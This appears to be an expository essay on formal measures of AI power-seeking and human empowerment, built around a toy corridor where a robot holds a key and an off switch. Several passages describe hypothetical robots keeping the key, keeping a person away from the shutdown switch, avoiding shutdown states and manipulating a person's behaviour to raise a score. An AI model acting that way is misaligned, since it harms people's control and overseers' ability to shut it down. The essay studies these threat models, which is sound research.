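# AI power-seeking and human empowerment as formal objectives: how far the symmetry goes

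## Two objectives built from the same quantity

An AI agent is a system that picks actions to reach some objective. Researchers have devised several measures of how much an agent could bring about from its current situation, such as how many different futures it could reach or how well it could do at a wide range of goals. We call these options measures.

Many writers on AI safety treat an agent that raises its own options measure as a danger to people. Others propose building agents whose whole objective is to raise the options measure of the people they serve. Heitzig and Potham (2025) bring both ideas together in the abstract of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they describe power-seeking by AI as a central worry of the field and say that power, as the ability to pursue diverse goals, "is essential for wellbeing". The question is whether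 the danger remains when an agent raises people's options measure instead of its own.

### A corridor with eight rooms

In a simple example, a person and a robot stand in a corridor with eight rooms leading off it, two unlocked and six locked. The robot carries the one key that fits every lock, in a compartment that only the robot can open. A switch on the wall turns the robot off permanently. Each room holds different things, and nobody has told the robot which room the person wants.

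Time runs in steps. A *state* is a full description of the world at one step, which here means where the person and the robot are, which doors are locked, who has the key, and whether the robot is running. An *action* is something an agent can do in one step. The person and the robot can each walk into an unlocked room, whoever has the key can lock or unlock one door, and the robot can hand the key over. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every state, such as "unlock the nearest locked door, and wait if none is left." A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, which the designer uses to specify what the agent should achieve.

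A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The standard version has one decision-maker, but the corridor has two, so a model of the robot's problem must also account for the person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on machine assistance, treats the person's behaviour as part of how the environment responds to the robot. Heitzig and Potham model people as separate players.

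The designer separately chooses how far ahead the agent looks, commonly by setting a discount rate or a horizon. A *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward delayed by k steps by γ^k. At γ = 0.9 a reward six steps away keeps about 53% of its value, and at γ = 0.5 it keeps less than 2%. With a *horizon* of n steps, the agent counts what can happen within n steps and ignores the rest. If the horizon is one step, the robot in the corridor can get into only two rooms, because unlocking a door uses up its step. If the horizon is two steps, it can get into any of the eight, so changing n alone quadruples its options.

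### The warning and the proposal

The warning goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their builders explicitly counteract the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win any more games if someone turns it off, so it acts to prevent that. More computers and energy help it win, so it takes them without regard to who gets hurt.

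In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credited Omohundro and gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent can threaten people without malice. If its only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, it has reason, in many situations, to gather unlimited resources and remove whatever might stop it, and human beings are both a possible obstacle and a supply of matter.

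Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals" and say that an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more of it. Their theorems concern when the best policy seeks power. From here on, *power-seeking* means choosing actions that lead to states where the agent's own options measure is higher. The term does not imply that the agent craves power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says that an AI need not "want" power in any human sense, and that its gain in power might be people's loss.

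The proposal has a less obvious origin in research on animals and simple robots. In two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one drive that would suit any organism or machine, so that engineers would not need to design a new goal for each case. They argued that a bacterium moving towards sugar, a chimpanzee striving for rank and a person saving money all become able to do more things. They called this quantity *empowerment* and summed up the drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". As a good rule of thumb for anyone who does not know what to do, they recommended actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. Within three years, Omohundro described much the same conduct as hazardous.

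Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied empowerment to helping people, which the 2005 papers had not addressed. They proposed that a robot should act to preserve and enlarge the *human's* empowerment. They hoped this would capture what is sensible in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws (do not harm people, obey them, preserve yourself) without requiring a robot to understand the word "harm". Salge summarized the aim in the World Economic Forum's *Why empowering robots is the key to working with them* (2017): "we want to live in a world where robots maintain our Empowerment."

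Du and colleagues have a more practical motive. Most assistive machines infer what a person wants and then help with that, but the inference can be wrong. If the robot in the corridor infers that the person wants room five and unlocks only that door, it hasn't helped someone who wanted room three. A robot that unlocks every door doesn't need to infer which room the person wants. Du and colleagues compare this to clearing a blocked hallway so that people can walk down it themselves, rather than picking them up and carrying them. Such an assistant is *goal-agnostic*, meaning that it does not try to learn what a particular person wants.

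Heitzig and Potham extend the idea from one person to whole populations. They think pursuing a suitable measure of human power "might constitute a beneficial objective" that is safer than giving an AI a direct account of what is good. Their newer paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), takes as its working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. An AI agent with such an objective is an *empowering assistant*, whether it serves one person or many.

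### One function, two agents

O_i(s) denotes how much agent i could bring about from state s. The warning about AI power-seeking concerns this quantity when i is the robot, and the proposal for human empowerment uses it with the person as i.

Salge and Polani make the substitution literally, applying one formula first to the robot's actuators and sensors and then to the human's. The formula measures how much an agent's actions could affect what that agent later senses. The robot chooses what to do in both cases. Heitzig and Potham (2026) write individual power as I_h(s), where h is the human. Turner and colleagues don't need this subscript because their models have only one agent. These papers use different formulas for O, which can rank the same two states differently, but each formula takes an agent and a state and returns a number.

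For now, we can crudely approximate O as the number of rooms an agent could get into within two steps while the other stands still.

| State of the corridor | Rooms for the robot | Rooms for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Six doors locked, robot has the key (the start) | 8 | 2 |
| All doors unlocked, robot has the key | 8 | 8 |
| Six doors locked, person has the key | 2 | 8 |
| Six doors locked, robot off with the key inside it | 0 | 2 |

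A robot that ranks states by its own column has no reason to unlock anything, a reason to keep the key, and a strong reason to keep the person away from the switch. If it ranks states by the person's column, it should open the doors or give up the key. Both columns use the same definition and differ only in whose moves are counted. The two columns need not conflict, as the second row shows, because both the robot and the person can use open doors.

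Counting rooms works here only because the rooms differ and the person can use all of them. Du and colleagues describe a similar scene in which one door is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as the door next to it. Opening those two doors adds nothing to what the person can bring about.

### Having options, using them, being built to pursue them

Three claims about an agent's options are easy to confuse: that it has them, that it pursues them as a means, and that they are its objective.

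*Having* options is a fact about a state and involves no motive. A person with eight open doors who spends the day in one room still has eight rooms to choose from. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish how much an agent could do in principle from the change it actually makes. Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with an agent that maximises empowerment. It may prefer a spot from which it could jump off a cliff, but it will not jump if the fall would break it.

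An agent pursues options *instrumentally* when they help it towards something else. If the robot is rewarded for fetching a book from room seven, which is locked, it will keep the key even though it gets no reward for having it. Bostrom likewise argues that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, an agent that places no value on its own survival will still try to survive so that it can do more for its goal. He doubts that an agent would lose interest in such options once it reached its goal. An agent that has made exactly the 32 paperclips it was supposed to make could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count repeatedly, if doing so sacrificed nothing it valued.

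Options are the *final* objective when a designer writes a measure of them into the reward itself. Heitzig and Potham reward their robot only for human power. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. Standard advice cautions against rewards of this kind. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and lose the game. For most people most of the time, options are like captured pieces, valuable for what they lead to, but these proposals reward them directly. Defenders answer that the assistant does not know what the person is trying to achieve, but the caution still applies.

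The warning and the proposal differ in more than i, because the role of the options differs as well as their owner. The warning is mainly about an agent's own options as a means, while the proposal is about other people's options as an end. There are two other combinations: the agent of the 2005 papers has its own options as an end, and an agent could enlarge people's options purely as a means to some other goal. Bostrom distrusts good conduct of this last kind, since the pi-calculating agent cooperates only as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turns on people when it does not. An empowering assistant escapes this objection because expanding people's options is its final objective. But it may still find its own options useful as a means to that objective.

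### What a claim of symmetry asserts

Anyone who says that the two objectives are symmetrical is making two assertions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Every failure that researchers expect of an agent raising its own options measure has a counterpart in an assistant raising a person's, and the same feature of the objective produces both. These failures are hoarding resources, resisting shutdown, manipulating people, lock-in (bringing about arrangements that nobody can later undo) and harming third parties. The common cause matters because, if two robots both kept the key for unrelated reasons, the resemblance would be a coincidence with no predictive value.

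If the two objectives share safeguards, a design change that prevents a failure under one should prevent it under the other. For example, Heitzig and Potham's robot uses soft maximisation, which means it chooses better-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the best-scoring one. They intend this to protect against over-optimising an imperfect measure. Soft maximisation should then also restrain an agent that scores actions by its own options.

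The two kinds of robot can fail in the same way but need different safeguards. Suppose that at the start, with six doors still locked, a robot of either kind refuses to open any door or hand over the key. If the robot maximises its own rooms, refusing is the best action under its objective, and only a new objective or an outside constraint will change its behaviour. If it maximises the person's rooms, handing over the key scores eight and refusing scores two, so the refusal must have another cause, perhaps what the robot assumes the person would do with the key or how far ahead it looks. Since the second robot's objective is not at fault, replacing it would be the wrong remedy.

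## Four ways to measure an agent's options

Counting rooms only approximates how much an agent could bring about. Research on AI power-seeking and human empowerment includes four exact measures: POWER, empowerment, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power. They agree on simple cases but disagree on others, so an assistant's behaviour can depend on which one its designer picks.

Two changes to the corridor simplify the calculations. The person must walk through an open door at the next step, and nobody who enters a room can leave it. A state that an agent can enter but not leave is called an *absorbing state*. The robot stands still. The person therefore makes exactly one choice, either between two open rooms or among eight.

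### POWER

Turner and colleagues represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from state s if it followed the best possible policy for R. Since nobody knows which R the agent will have, they average over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

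E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D, and γ is the discount rate. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The best policy is to enter the best open room and collect its reward forever, so V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The fractions cancel, and POWER is simply the expected highest of k random numbers, where k is the number of open rooms. On average, k random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, which puts the highest point at k/(k + 1). Two open rooms give POWER of 2/3, and eight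 give 8/9. (If the person could also wait in the corridor forever, that would be one more option, and the figures would be 3/4 and 9/10.)

POWER depends heavily on the choice of D. If D puts all the reward in room one, and room one is already open, POWER is the same whether two doors are open or eight. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has maximal POWER under a distribution that rewards only that dead end.

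### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues based their measure on information theory, the mathematics of communication. They treated an agent's actions as messages and what the agent later senses as the received signal. *Empowerment — an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) sets out the formula in detail.

It starts from *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and an even choice among eight rooms has 3. *Mutual information*, I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A), is the amount by which learning the action A reduces uncertainty about the later state S′. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

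𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is an action or a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. The p(a) that achieves it is used only to score the state. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that an agent driven by empowerment does not choose its actions according to this distribution.

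If each action has exactly one outcome, H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment reduces to log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Two open rooms give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. When outcomes are uncertain, this shortcut fails, and researchers find the best p(a) with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Opening six more doors therefore triples empowerment but raises POWER by only a third. A ninth room would raise POWER only if it were better than the eight already open, which happens one time in nine. Even then the gain is usually small, because the best of eight is already close to the top of the scale. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average, over D, of the highest reward available anywhere, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it can never pass 1. Empowerment gains one bit every time the number of rooms doubles, however many there are already.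 Going from eight rooms to sixteen raises empowerment from 3 bits to 4 and POWER from 0.89 to 0.94.

How quickly POWER flattens as rooms are added depends on D. Suppose each room has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless. Two open rooms then give POWER of about 0.020, and eight give about 0.077, nearly four times as much. For someone who needs something rare, POWER is nearly proportional to the number of open rooms.

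### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximisation. They measure the information that a person's actions carry under the way the person and the robot really behave, partly because real behaviour is all that an assistant can observe. For a single step they use

I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s_t, a_t) / P(s⁺ | s_t) ) ]

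where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the person's action, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, with near futures more likely than distant ones. The top of the fraction is the probability of that future given the action. The bottom is its probability averaged over everything the person might do. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Effective empowerment adds these terms up over time:

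𝓔(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the robot's, and the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards.

In the corridor only the first step contributes, because the person's actions have no effect once they are in a permanent room. A person who picks evenly among the open doors has 1 bit with two doors and 3 bits with eight, the same as ordinary empowerment. Someone who chooses room one nine times out of ten, and spreads the other choices evenly, has 0.47 bits with two doors and 0.75 with eight. Someone who always chooses room one has 0 bits in both cases, even though they get exactly what they want. The measure is higher when behaviour is more varied, so an assistant could raise it by changing how the person acts.

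Myers and colleagues also describe the one-step information as the distance from the average future to the farthest future that any action can produce, but this holds only if a person's choices already achieve the channel capacity. Otherwise, the information is an average distance, which is smaller than the maximum.

### Goal-attainment power

The measure in Heitzig and Potham (2026) brings goals back in. A goal g is a set of states that count as success, such as "the person is in room five". C_h(s, g) is how well person h could attain g from state s, and they calculate it step by step:

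- C_h(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g.
- C_h(s, g) = 0 if s does not satisfy g and is terminal, meaning that nothing further can happen.
- C_h(s, g) = γ_h × E[ C_h(s′, g) ] otherwise.

The next state is s′, and γ_h is a discount rate for delay. The average E depends on what the person would do *if* they were pursuing g, and on what the robot and other people do. C_h(s, g) is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. Individual power combines these numbers over all possible goals:

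I_h(s) = log₂ Σ C_h(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the set of possible goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1.

Suppose the goals are the eight rooms and the person never makes mistakes. Each open room then contributes γ_h^ζ and each locked room contributes 0. With γ_h close to 1, two open rooms give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. With γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the scores are 0.70 and 2.70, still 2 bits apart. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal. Standing in the corridor would then count as a goal already attained, and the scores with γ_h close to 1 would be 1.58 and 3.17 bits. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment, and the figures below are also calculated without it.

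Much of this formula follows from axioms, conditions that Heitzig and Potham think any measure of power should meet. Several of them require that the labels of goals don't matter, that a goal the person cannot reach contributes nothing, and that goals two states serve equally well don't affect which state ranks higher. Together, these imply that the measure must add up some function of C over all the goals. Three further axioms determine the rest.

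- *Reliability preference.* Moving some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise power. This makes the function convex, so that it rises ever more steeply.
- *Delay invariance.* Shrinking every C by the same factor must not change which of two states ranks higher. This leaves only powers of C, and convexity then requires ζ > 1.
- *Composition additivity.* Power over two unconnected situations must be the sum of the power in each. If the person can choose between two rooms here and, separately, among four rooms in another building, there are eight combinations. The logarithm turns that multiplication into addition: 1 bit plus 2 bits is 3 bits.

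The logarithm in this measure therefore reflects a rule about independent choices, and it doesn't mean that extra options matter less and less to the person. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had simply chosen the logarithm, calling the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The formula for C is still partly a choice, because their axioms allow a family of formulas, from which they pick the simplest.

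### Where the measures disagree

The table below gives scores for five versions of the corridor. A chute is a passage that drops the person into a random room. POWER uses rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, effective empowerment assumes that the person's goals vary evenly from one occasion to the next, and goal-attainment power uses ζ = 2 with γ_h close to 1.

| Corridor | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
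|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two open rooms | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight open rooms | 0.89 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two chutes, each leading to one of two rooms on a coin toss | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One chute leading to any of eight rooms at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Eight open rooms, error-prone person | 0.89 | 3 | 3 | 1.34 |

**Chance.** Empowerment is the same for two open rooms and for two coin-toss chutes, because in both cases anyone who sees where the person ends up can tell which way they went. But a person who wants one particular room can get it for certain with the open rooms and only half the time with the chutes. Goal-attainment power is 1 bit for the rooms and 0 for the chutes because of the exponent ζ. With ζ = 1, the chutes' four probabilities of one half would add up to 2, and the two cases would tie.

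Empowerment does fall when chance mixes up the results of different actions. If each of two doors leads to the expected room 90% of the time and to the other room 10%, empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Goal-attainment power drops to 0.70 bits, and POWER falls only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63.

Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly because it gives the single chute a score of −3. A person who fully controls which of eight rooms they enter has +3 bits, and ζ = 2 gives the opposite score, −3, when chance controls it completely. Their own requirement that every state belong to some goal weakens this argument, because it rules out negative scores.

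**Time.** Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon of n steps, and that the result can vary widely with n. Suppose the person must now return to the corridor after each visit to a room. Empowerment is then 3 bits when n is odd, because the person ends up in one of eight rooms, and 0 when n is even, because they are back in the corridor. It never converges as n grows, while POWER approaches 0.69 as γ approaches 1.

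They also describe two environments with the same empowerment but different POWER. For example, a person in a building might choose between two rooms and then between two more. In one version the first choice fixes the second, and in the other the two choices are independent. The person could be in either of two places at each step, so empowerment is 1 bit in both versions. But the second version has four possible routes instead of two, and its POWER is higher if all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

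This objection applies to empowerment over end states, and Turner and colleagues accept that a different definition might avoid it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition that covers the whole route and lets the agent react along the way. Under that definition, empowerment is 1 bit in the first version and 2 bits in the second.

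**Mistakes.** The error-prone person in the last row sometimes picks the wrong door. The right door has a weight of 9 and every wrong door has a weight of 1, so the chance of success is 9 in 10 with two open doors and 9 in 16 with eight. Goal-attainment power is 0.70 bits with two doors, 1.34 with eight and 1.17 with sixteen. It peaks at eight doors. Heitzig and Potham derive a general rule that if the right door has weight w, the best number of doors is (w − 1)/(ζ − 1). This rule requires ζ to be above 1, because with ζ = 1, adding doors would never lower the score.

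Empowerment stays at 3 bits with eight doors and rises to 4 with sixteen, because the formula uses the best possible p(a) regardless of how the person actually chooses. Standard POWER also assumes perfect choices. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that anyone has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent actually knows. If the error-prone person's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong doors, this variant gives 0.63 for two doors, 0.69 for eight and 0.65 for sixteen. It also penalises overlong menus, so a measure can account for mistakes without Heitzig and Potham's formula if it uses a realistic model of behaviour.

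Effective empowerment uses a person's real behaviour but doesn't distinguish mistakes from intended actions. A person who walks through the wrong door affects the future as much as one who walks through the right door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate the two by dividing the information in a person's actions into *goal revelation*, which is the part that reveals the person's goal, and a remainder that comes from randomness in how the person pursues it. For the error-prone person facing eight doors, only 0.78 of the 3 bits reveal the goal, and the other 2.22 come from slips.

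Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice, goal-attainment power is never lower than empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ = 1 and the person is fully rational. Under these conditions, goal-attainment power is log₂ Z, where Z is the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. These highest probabilities limit how much the results of different actions can differ, and the proof shows that an outcome can therefore carry at most log₂ Z bits of information about the action on average, so empowerment cannot exceed log₂ Z. In random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, goal-attainment power averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment 0.59.

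The bound fails if the person makes mistakes. With ζ = 1, the error-prone person in front of eight open doors has 2.17 bits of goal-attainment power, less than the 3 bits of empowerment. The bound can also fail for a perfectly rational person if ζ is above 1, as Heitzig and Potham's axioms require. With the two coin-toss chutes, for example, goal-attainment power is 0 bits and empowerment is 1 bit. For ζ above 1, the proof covers only a version of empowerment that penalizes uncertain outcomes.

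**Options that nobody wants.** Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches that serve none of them, and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the switches work and every goal is blocked. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any goal for certain. The person can attain one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, which blocks every goal.

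Goal-attainment power avoids this only if the list of goals is sensible. If every pattern of switches were also a goal, the switches would look valuable again. If "be in room one" were split into "be in room one with the lamp on" and "be in room one with the lamp off", room one would count twice, provided the person could control the lamp. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor list can distort the measure, and that someone could manipulate it. POWER has the same problem with the distribution D, because giving every state its own random reward makes switch patterns as valuable as rooms.

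The measures also diverge in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal and the simulated person always took the best action. Empowerment ranked about four in five pairs of states in the same order as goal-attainment power. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 58% of the time, compared with the 2% expected from random picks. The measures are therefore related, but agents that maximised different ones would often head for different states.

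### What each measure assumes

| Measure | Behaviour of the agent or person | Goals | Other agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Best possible for each reward function | Many reward functions, weighted by D | Part of the environment | Discount rate γ |
| Empowerment | Whatever would carry the most information | None | Part of the environment, so the robot's policy must be fixed first | Horizon of n steps |
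| Effective empowerment | Real | None | The robot's real policy | Discount rate γ |
| Goal-attainment power | A model of real behaviour for each goal | A list, with equal weight for each | The robot's policy, and other people's behaviour averaged over their possible goals | Discount rate γ_h |

The column on other agents matters most when the robot is choosing what to do. Suppose all eight doors are open, but the robot locks whichever door the person approaches. The person then has no options, but a measure can reflect this only if its calculation includes the robot's policy. A robot that evaluates the person's options must therefore make assumptions about its own future behaviour.

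Goal-attainment power requires the most knowledge to measure. Even a goal-agnostic robot needs a model of what the person would do for every goal on the list, including goals they have never had, and errors in that model make the score wrong. The robot can estimate effective empowerment from observed behaviour without such a model, but the estimate then covers only what the person already tends to do.

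### Cheap substitutes

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation in large environments, so experiments often use a simpler substitute. Du and colleagues simulate random behaviour many times and measure the variance of the final states, which depends on how far apart the states are as well as on the number of options. Suppose the eight rooms stand in a row, one metre apart, and only the two at the ends are open. If a person picks an open room at random, the variance of their final position is 12.25 square metres. Opening the six doors in between raises empowerment from 1 bit to 3 but lowers the variance to 5.25, so a robot that maximised the variance would keep those doors locked.

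Random behaviour also rarely uncovers options that take several deliberate steps, such as fetching a key and then unlocking a door. Myers and colleagues tested this substitute in a grid world where an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, an assistant using the substitute did about as well as one using their own method. In harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

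Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, aim to preserve another agent's choices. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, they too use the diversity of states that the other agent can reach. The simplest version is to count those states. If every action has one certain outcome, the count loses no information about empowerment, which is its logarithm. When outcomes are random, counting can overstate the person's options. The single chute that leads to a random room gives the person eight reachable states, as many as eight open doors would, although the person has no control over which room they reach.

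Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate effective empowerment directly. The networks learn how much more likely a future state becomes once the person's action is known, and the assistant's reward is the logarithm of that ratio. The method doesn't need to simulate random behaviour and works with images as input. But the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues say could be difficult in practice.

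## Why an agent's pursuit of its own options is thought dangerous

A high score on an options measure harms nobody by itself. The warning about AI power-seeking rests on three further premises:

1. For most objectives, the best behaviour keeps the agent's options open.
2. The same holds for agents that fall short of the best behaviour, as real ones do.
3. What the agent gains, other people lose.

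Turner and colleagues proved a version of the first premise, and a later paper extended the result towards the second. Neither paper proves the third, and without it the first two give people little reason to worry.

### Counting objectives by shuffling rewards

POWER depends on the distribution D of reward functions, so a claim about "most" objectives needs a way of counting that doesn't depend on one choice of D. Turner and colleagues count by shuffling rewards among states.

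Suppose there is no person in the corridor, every door is unlocked, and the robot must end up permanently either parked in one of the eight rooms or switched off, which gives nine possible final states. A *permutation* of a reward function reassigns its nine values among these states, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that its permutations can produce. The argument has four steps.

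1. Take any reward function in the orbit that makes being off strictly the best outcome.
2. Swap the reward for being off with the reward for room one. Room one is now strictly best, so the robot should stay on.
3. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one.
4. Each reward function that favours being off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, and being off can never win a majority of the orbit.

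The same swap works with each of the other seven rooms. If the nine numbers all differ, the orbit has 362,880 members, and being off is best in 40,320 of them, or one in nine.

In the theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply the same shuffling to whole distributions of reward functions, so they don't have to choose a particular D.

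The general version compares what an agent can do after two actions, such as going left and going right. Each policy produces a record of how much time, discounted by γ, the agent spends in each state. Suppose the records available after going right include a relabelled copy of all those available after going left, and the agent can reach each side only by choosing it now. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Few environments have such exact symmetry.

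Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry because it applies only to long-run behaviour. An agent that maximises its *average* reward over unlimited time can ignore whatever it collects before it settles in one state or a repeating cycle of states. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns worth considering, then for most reward functions the best policy ends up in the larger set.

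Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent has at least two other such states to choose from, most reward functions make it better to settle in one of the others. The agent may still pass through the state, as a robot can cross the middle of a room without staying there. But these models represent shutdown as an absorbing state, which the robot can never leave, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids entering it. If someone could later switch the robot back on, the off state would no longer be absorbing, and the corollary would not rule out entering it.

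### Having power and going after it

Optimal agents don't always seek power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. From the starting point of a small environment, one move keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4. Another move leads more directly to two of the three and has a POWER of 2/3. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second move is optimal two times in three, because the best final state is usually one of those two and the first move takes longer to reach them. The theorems avoid this problem at forks where each choice closes off the states reachable through the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, as permanent shutdown is.

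Bostrom's thesis infers from the usefulness of power that agents will probably pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the broader objection that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, since the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve itself first.

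Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices become more likely. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often. Across a wider range of decisions, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last resembles Turner and colleagues' result. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

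Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the warning, and drops rewards at each step to assume only an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn in a way that favours no outcome over another. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first, and almost certain to if the range is wider in every direction.

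Most real choices give up some options to gain others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose the robot in the corridor must pick between two chutes. The first lets it rule out one room and drops it into one of the other seven at random. The second lets it name a room, then sends it there three times in ten and to each of the other rooms one time in ten. A robot that only wants to avoid one room should take the first chute, which is certain to succeed, since the second would succeed nine times in ten. A robot that wants one particular room should take the second, because three in ten beats one in seven. No ranking of the two chutes by power predicts both robots' choices.

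Tarsney points out an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser could do better without it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The first premise is therefore strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-total control. It supports much weaker predictions about an agent in a crowded world like ours, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things the agent might want.

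### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. The result covers any procedure that takes some settings, such as a reward function, and produces the odds of ending up in each set of outcomes. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from set A to set B if some permutation of the settings makes it favour B whenever it previously favoured A. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same settings twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For an optimal robot choosing between being off and being in one of eight rooms, n is 8.

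The video game Pac-Man illustrates this. The character can die to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from death to survival, as is one that picks among the three outcomes at random. A six-position dial that leads to the ghost only at position one is also retargetable, but a procedure that always picks the ghost is not. Since a dial has no goals, the result evidently concerns how decisions vary with the settings, regardless of what the agent wants.

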